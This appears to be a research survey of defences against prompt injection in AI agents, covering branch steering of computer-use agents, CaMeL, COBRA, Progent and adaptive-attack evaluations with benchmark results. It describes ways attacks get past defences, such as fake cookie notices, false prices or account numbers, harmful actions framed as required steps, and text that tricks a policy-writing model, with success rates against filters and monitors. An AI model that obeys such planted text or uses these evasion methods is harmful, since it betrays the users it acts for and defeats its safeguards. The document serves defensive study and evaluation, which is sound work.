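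Both assumptions failed. Some advert formats let the advertiser supply part of the page's structure, so an advert posing as a cookie notice no longer appeared as an advert in that structure. In another attack, the first model chose the wrong link and gave a plausible reason, and the second model accepted the answer. This attack got past both checks even at a setting that tolerated many false alarms.

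| Check | Fake cookie notices caught | Harmless tasks wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Agreement between models | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two rows cannot be compared directly because each check faced a different kind of advert. The samples are also tiny, and a task counts as wrongly stopped if a false alarm occurred in any of up to five attempts. Even so, the results are discouraging. The experimenters had told both checking models to look for this trick, yet the models missed about half of the fakes, and each wrongly stopped three of the eight browser tasks.

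Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices, which involve the same click as the fake ones. Broadening the checks to cover other attacks would block more legitimate work. Using both checks also raised CaMeL's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

### From clicks to network requests

Provenance labels can prevent branch steering if they cover decisions as well as data, as they do in the language of Garby and colleagues. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, follows the same rule. Under this rule, a payment that runs only because an email said it was due counts as untrusted, even if the user supplied the payee and the amount.

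This rule would allow few actions by an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Most branches depend on what the screen shows, which may include text from anyone, so most clicks would be untrusted. Allowing only the safe clicks would require knowing in advance what each click does.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent's actions on a website from the HTTP requests the browser sends. The same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. But the browser has to send a request to change anything on the site, and that request identifies the operation. On GitLab, a code-hosting site, a request to add an access key looks the same however the agent came to send it.

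Rules about the agent's own actions are easier to get around. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from going directly to a certain site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

A policy on requests depends on knowing what a site's requests mean. Meng and colleagues propose an agent site map, a list of the site's operations with the request and data fields for each. They expect website developers to write these lists, as many already write files that specify which pages search engines should visit.

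### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combine request checks with a fixed plan. Their system, COBRA, attaches separate limits to each branch. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an item if it costs no more than $50:

1. The planner writes a program with one branch that buys the item and one that stops. It works from the user's request and from site and tool descriptions that the user has approved.
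2. Ordinary code picks out the branches. The planner, which still has not seen the page, writes limits for each one. The buying branch may send a request to the shop's checkout with a price of at most $50.
3. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model reads the price as a number. Ordinary code compares the number with $50 and selects a branch.
4. A proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the network, compares the outgoing request with the limits of the current branch. A second proxy does the same for tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol.
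5. When the branch ends, its permissions lapse.

If false text on the page makes the model read $40 for an item that costs $80, the agent follows the plan's branch for buying it. The proxy still blocks the checkout request if it contains the real price. If the user has not provided a sensitive value that the plan needs, and no approved source can supply it, COBRA asks the user for it before the run begins, so text on a web page cannot prompt the question.

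Zingrillo and colleagues describe their goal as data-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot influence which permitted branch runs. COBRA's mechanism achieves less than this, because false data still determined which branch ran in this example, and the limit on the request prevented the harm. An attacker could also make the model read the price of a $40 item as $60. The agent would then skip the purchase, and no request would break a limit.

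Meng and colleagues present ceLLMate as a defence against branch steering. It enforces a policy selected for the task without tracking the agent's progress through a plan. Zingrillo and colleagues object that permissions meant for one part of a task may therefore remain available in another. COBRA avoids this by changing the permissions at each branch, but it relies on the planner to write the right limits for each one.

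### The effect of site maps

The clearest test of the request check used WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Without a site map, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. It blocked all five attacks that involved another site but let through the 14 that misused an operation on the permitted site. With site maps for GitLab and Reddit, it blocked all 19 attacks and still completed every harmless task.

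In one case, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted text led to a request for a new access key. Both operations belong to the same site, so COBRA could tell them apart only by using the site map.

Two of WASP's 21 attacks fall outside COBRA's scope. They use the request the user authorised and change only the meaning of its text. A proxy can check that a comment goes to the right page, but no fixed rule can determine whether the comment is offensive or misleading.

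These attacks also tell the agent to do something new, so the fall from 14 of 19 to 0 of 19 is more evidence about the request check than about branch steering.

### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built a separate benchmark for branch steering, STEER-Bench. Its 101 tasks include bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to a patient's dose. They combined these tasks into 199 attacked runs and 138 harmless ones. COBRA blocked every attack and kept 97% of the utility of the earlier design by Foerster and colleagues. It blocked a legitimate action in four of the harmless runs, and in all four the limits had changed between branches or built up across nested ones.

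The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier design and 94.4% against an ordinary agent that chooses each action as it goes, so a fixed plan gave almost no protection. Both rates are best read as about nine in ten, because only 74 of the attacked runs were suitable for these two systems, and the averages appear to weight each group of tasks by the larger number of runs used to test COBRA.

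The experimenters also turned off COBRA's protections one at a time to test what each one contributed. Attacks aimed at the missing protection then succeeded in 55% to 100% of runs, depending on which one was off. This is good evidence that the protections do different jobs.

The 0% result is weaker evidence of how well COBRA would work elsewhere. The same team designed the benchmark and the defence. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so steering within those limits, like the skipped purchase, would not count. COBRA's threat model assumes an attacker who knows how the system works but cannot see the plan for the current task or adapt to it, whereas Foerster and colleagues had assumed one who could roughly predict the plan.

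Four published benchmarks, including WASP, provide an outside test of COBRA with 1,312 attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues count 1,259 of these as within COBRA's scope, and COBRA blocked all of them. Among the 53 excluded attacks, 30 use channels that the proxies do not inspect, such as email protocols, but the fixed plan still stopped them. In another 13, a tool server receives an ordinary call and secretly does something harmful.

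### The price of tighter limits

COBRA's results on ordinary work depend heavily on which models it uses. Each figure below is the share of 361 computer tasks completed within five attempts.

| Model operating the screen | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 23.5% | 36.8%, with GPT-5 as planner |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5%, with the same model as planner |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8%, with the same model as planner |

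The first row compares a small model working alone with a small model that follows a much stronger model's plans, so the gain does not come from the security design. When the same model does both the planning and the execution, COBRA completes 12 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks.

The sites in this test had no approved site maps, so COBRA enforced only the looser rule about which sites the agent may contact. Zingrillo and colleagues therefore measured utility on a wide range of tasks under one level of protection and got their best WASP result under another.

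Few websites publish such maps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a map of it. The drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. Someone must still correct the drafts and keep them up to date, and the user must approve each version. Site owners are best placed to maintain the maps, but those who earn money from advertising may not want to help agents replace human visitors.

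Some values never appear in a request. If a shop's checkout request lists only item numbers, the proxy cannot check the price. COBRA then has to rely on the vision model's reading of the screen, which an attacker may have influenced.

Zingrillo and colleagues also merged five plans into one, which raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. The merged plan keeps the alternative routes from all five, so it depends even more on each branch having the right limits.

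### From one agent to several

All of these experiments tested a single agent, with its work split between a planner and quarantined models. None had an orchestrator instructing sub-agents, so the success rates do not carry over to multi-agent systems.

Multi-CaMeL also permits branch steering, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. A fake error report could therefore harm a system that is safe from hijacking if its plan responds to errors by running something dangerous. Plans that call named tools have fewer branches than plans that operate a screen, as the AgentDojo figures show. But an orchestrator expected to recover from ordinary errors would need many more branches.

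Limits on each branch should also help in multi-agent systems. The agents' tools usually have names and arguments, so enforcing a policy does not require interpreting clicks. In the spreadsheet example, the fallback could allow the code agent to run only one approved converter on one file. A false error report would then waste some time but could not start the attacker's program.

However, the orchestrator's plan contains the branch, while the sub-agent makes the tool call. The instruction to the sub-agent would have to include the limits, perhaps in a signed grant like those in *DelegateGuard*. COBRA's tests did not cover this. The instruction is also usually free text. A proxy could check which agent receives it, but would find its meaning as hard to judge as that of a GitLab comment.

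## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Zingrillo and colleagues assumed in their tests of COBRA that the attacker cannot adapt to the plan. Most tests of the other defences don't cover adaptation either, because they use static attacks such as AgentDojo's. Other researchers have tested defences against adaptive attackers.

### Why the tester has to know the design

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know their designs. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak, and attackers can often infer them by trial and error.

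The same idea can be put in symbols. Let s(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D, and let 𝒜 be the set of attacks that someone with a given knowledge and budget could find. The defence's real weakness is

V(D) = max s(a, D), over all a in 𝒜

Testing one attack gives one value of s(a, D), which is at most V(D). A high value proves that the defence is weak, but a low value could mean either that the defence is strong or that the tester chose a poor attack.

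Research on image classifiers showed how easily testers choose poor attacks. An adversarial image has been altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Many published defences against such images did well against fixed attacks but failed when other researchers adapted a known attack to them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a later study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks and missed the weaknesses.

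Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models has neglected this lesson. They also think language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Simple algorithms reliably find adversarial images with little compute, but automated attacks on language models are slow and often do worse than experienced human attackers. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

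### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some texts, score them against the defended system, keep the best, and use the results to propose more. They drew on four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they produce new texts:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help.
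- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful texts.
- Search has a model rewrite the most promising texts over many rounds, as in an evolutionary algorithm.
- Human attackers rely on their own ingenuity, and more than 500 people took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the best automated result for each.

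| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training the model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering by a classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filtering by a classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
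| A check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them.

Spotlighting marks passages so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both defences assume that a model focused on the user's task will ignore planted instructions. That assumption failed when one attack text presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. The fake error reports used in control-flow hijacking also present harmful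 actions this way.

PromptGuard, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, failed because many of the successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and did not appear to override the user's instructions. A classifier could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

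MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacking model had information about how MELON works.

On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants broke every scenario. This shows that an automated attack can miss weaknesses that people find. It does not mean that a typical contestant beats the algorithm, because a scenario counted as broken if any one contestant broke it.

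None of the twelve defences was out-of-band, and the study did not include CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped to design. The results are strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist planted text, but they do not show how well rules enforced by ordinary code would withstand adaptive attacks.

### AutoDojo's test of ten defences

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, AutoDojo, uses AgentDojo's tasks but generates new attacks for each defended agent. A model reads a ranking of earlier attempts, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new attack. It repeats this six times. The benchmark includes four defences that limit what an agent can do and six that mark or filter text.

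This attacker is much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues assumed. It learns only how often each text succeeded and is not told which defence is in place. It must also write one text that works across several users' requests.

The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The utility figures come from runs without attacks.

| Defence | Utility | Static attack | AutoDojo attack |
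|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

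Ma and colleagues highlight five defences that did well against the static attack, and report that only Progent held against the adaptive one. In their full results, CaMeL and ROPE also held. ROPE, which several of the same researchers developed, blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. In all three defences, ordinary code makes the final decision about a call. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and the attack success rate against it more than doubled under the adaptive attack.

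Some adaptive rates are lower than the static ones because AutoDojo must report a newly written text, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best.

One case explains why PIGuard's rate rose from zero to 28%. A user asked an agent to pay a bill that the attacker had tampered with. PIGuard removed most of the static attack because the text looked like a set of instructions. The adaptive version presented a false account number as part of an ordinary bill, with little that looked like an instruction, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

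Attacks on PIGuard also succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to find out:

- 17.3% when the request specified the action and all its details;
- 31.1% when the agent had to find a detail, such as the amount of a bill;
- 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked.

Only 24 of the 389 attacks were of the last kind, so that figure is rough. The rate stayed at or below 11% for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE on all three kinds of request. For many of the most open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read information, which also stops the agent from doing what the user wanted.

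Progent's result depends on the model running the agent. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in about 30 cases and the static one in about 32. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 1.5% under the static attack to 3.6% under the adaptive one. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a version of Progent in which a cheaper model updated the policy, then tested them on a version using GPT-4o. An attacker who developed attacks against the GPT-4o version might do better.

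CaMeL's 0% attack success rate is also specific to GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.4-mini, both attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, always in travel tasks. Some of these successful attacks may have changed only what the agent told the user, which CaMeL does not try to prevent.

### What one hand-written attack can show

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran a second test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They ran AgentDojo tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both operated the agent and wrote Progent's policies. Their adaptive attack targeted the policy-writing step by presenting the harmful action as harmless and already approved, so that the model would add the tool needed for that action to the policy.

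| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which could mean that Progent is a strong defence or that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording, meant to persuade the policy writer, also made the agent less likely to follow the instructions. They did not test the same text on an undefended agent. If it also fails there, its failure against Progent is weak evidence that Progent works.

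The averages also hide differences between tasks. Office tasks make up a third of the average, and no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. The attack success rate on Slack tasks fell from 10.8% to 4.2% under the adaptive attack, but on banking tasks it rose from 1.9% to 3.7%.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the study three times and got similar results, so the results are less likely to be due to chance. But all three runs used the same attack template, so they provide no evidence about other attacks. A hand-written template is only one guess at V(D), and a weak template can make almost any defence look strong.

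Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attack methods, giving each the same number of tries. Against DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time, while the best of the earlier methods succeeded 5.7% of the time. A tester with only the earlier methods would have concluded that DataFilter resists adaptive attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their result as one preliminary data point. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. They say the most important missing test is an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the policy allows.

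### Attacks found by people

Public competitions can test many more attacks than a single research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an early example, a month-long contest. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on agents based on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

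The scenarios resemble control-flow hijacking more than most of AgentDojo's do, because each harmful action relates to the agent's current task. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might mark an urgent message as read. Some attack strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers. But each attack had to work in one turn, so participants could not build up a deception over several exchanges. The models in the contest also had no outside defences such as Progent or CaMeL.

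Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of attacks that worked. A low success rate per attempt would therefore give little protection against someone who could keep trying.

### Attacks found by groups of agents

Many of the attacks that people found in that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether new attacks would work against these models.

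The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents propose texts, test them on the target model, and share their notes and best results. Each agent can test up to 20 texts per scenario, so the group can test up to 320. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
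|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more robust than the other models, but attacks still succeeded against it in about a third of the scenarios. When a weaker Gemini model ran the attack, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. As an attacker, Argon was better at making the planted action seem necessary for the user's task, the same disguise that had worked against Prompt Sandwiching.

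The planted goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring, so these rates do not measure how often real attacks would do harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model can identify whose instructions to follow, separately from whether it can detect danger. A model might follow planted instructions less often if the action were plainly harmful.

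Kurakin and colleagues also turned off the defences Google uses outside the model. In a small test with those defences on, a version of the attack run by GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. That test used different tasks and a weaker attacker, so we cannot tell from it how much those defences helped.

### Separating guarantees from measurements

An attack success rate of 0% can mean that a rule makes the attack impossible or that the attacks weren't good enough, and these two cases need different tests. CaMeL's interpreter runs only calls that the plan provides for, so an attacker can't add a call by rewording the attack. Trying thousands of attack texts against that rule would mainly test for bugs in the software.

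A tester should examine the assumptions behind a defence's guarantee and the harms it doesn't cover. For CaMeL, that includes whether untrusted text can reach the planner, whether the labels are correct, and how much damage false values can do within the plan. Progent strictly enforces its policy, but a model updates that policy after reading untrusted text, so that model should be tested against adaptive attacks.

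Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to falsify labels, trick the user into approving an action, or extract information through side channels. Their experiment covered only a small part of it.

Experimenters should also check how their software counts successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues confirmed each success by hand, and warn that models used as graders can be fooled in the same way as the models they grade.

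### Stating the attacker's knowledge and budget

An attack success rate means little unless readers also know which parts of the defence the attacker could see, which model or people wrote the attacks, what feedback they received, and how many attempts they had.

Giving the attacker full knowledge of a defence does not guarantee a strong test, because extra information can make a particular attacker weaker. AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave it details such as PIGuard's scores. The attacking model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that were less persuasive to the agent.

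The number of attempts matters because a small chance of success builds up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about an 80% chance of succeeding within 320 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are harder than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Assuming independence, the 4.7% rate would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. A test should therefore report success rates for several numbers of attempts, since the rate for one attempt doesn't determine the others.

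Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A company may reasonably also care how hard a defence is to break, since one that takes days to break can deter a casual attacker. But once someone has found an attack text that works, others may be able to reuse it with little effort.

### Reporting utility beside security

Ma and colleagues found that Progent's effect on utility varied by benchmark. On AgentDojo, it reduced utility by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 28 of 60 tasks without a defence and four with Progent.

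AgentDyn reports that CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on every model tested, but it also completed no tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues found a larger loss of utility than Ma and colleagues did on AgentDojo, probably because a much weaker model wrote the policies. Evaluations should therefore measure utility with the same models and settings as security. They should also report the number of model calls and requests for user approval, because both affect whether people keep the defence switched on.

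### What a zero can rule out

A test that records no successful attacks still allows for some chance of success. Suppose the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For each model, none of the 949 attacks on Multi-CaMeL succeeded, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/949, or 0.32%. The 0.4% given earlier comes from a more cautious two-sided 95% interval.

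If the true success rate were 0.32%, an attacker who made another 949 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The result therefore does not rule out that a persistent attacker would probably break the system.

The 949 attacks pair 97 user tasks with a limited set of attack goals, so they are not 949 independent pieces of evidence. The upper bound would be higher if the attempts were related, and about 3% if each user task counted only once.

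More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Against the three weaker attackers, Gemini 4 Argon had no failures in 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. But when Argon itself ran the attack, the failure rate was 13%.

### Testing the whole system

All the adaptive studies above tested single models or single agents, not orchestrators that pass work to sub-agents, so they could not detect boundary laundering. Peters-Gill and colleagues detected it on MultiAgentDojo, using only AgentDojo's fixed attack texts.

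An adaptive test of multi-CaMeL would give the attacker a description of the agents, the tools each one has, and the protocol they use to communicate. The attacker could then write text that targets the last agent in a chain, or a fallback the orchestrator is likely to include in its plan. The test should be repeated with the same attacker against a single agent that has all the tools, to show how much of the risk comes from dividing the work.

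Testing each part separately is still useful because it shows which one failed. If an attack gets past a filter but a permission check blocks it, the defence as a whole succeeds even though the filter failed. The developer needs to know this before relaxing the permission check to let the system complete more tasks.
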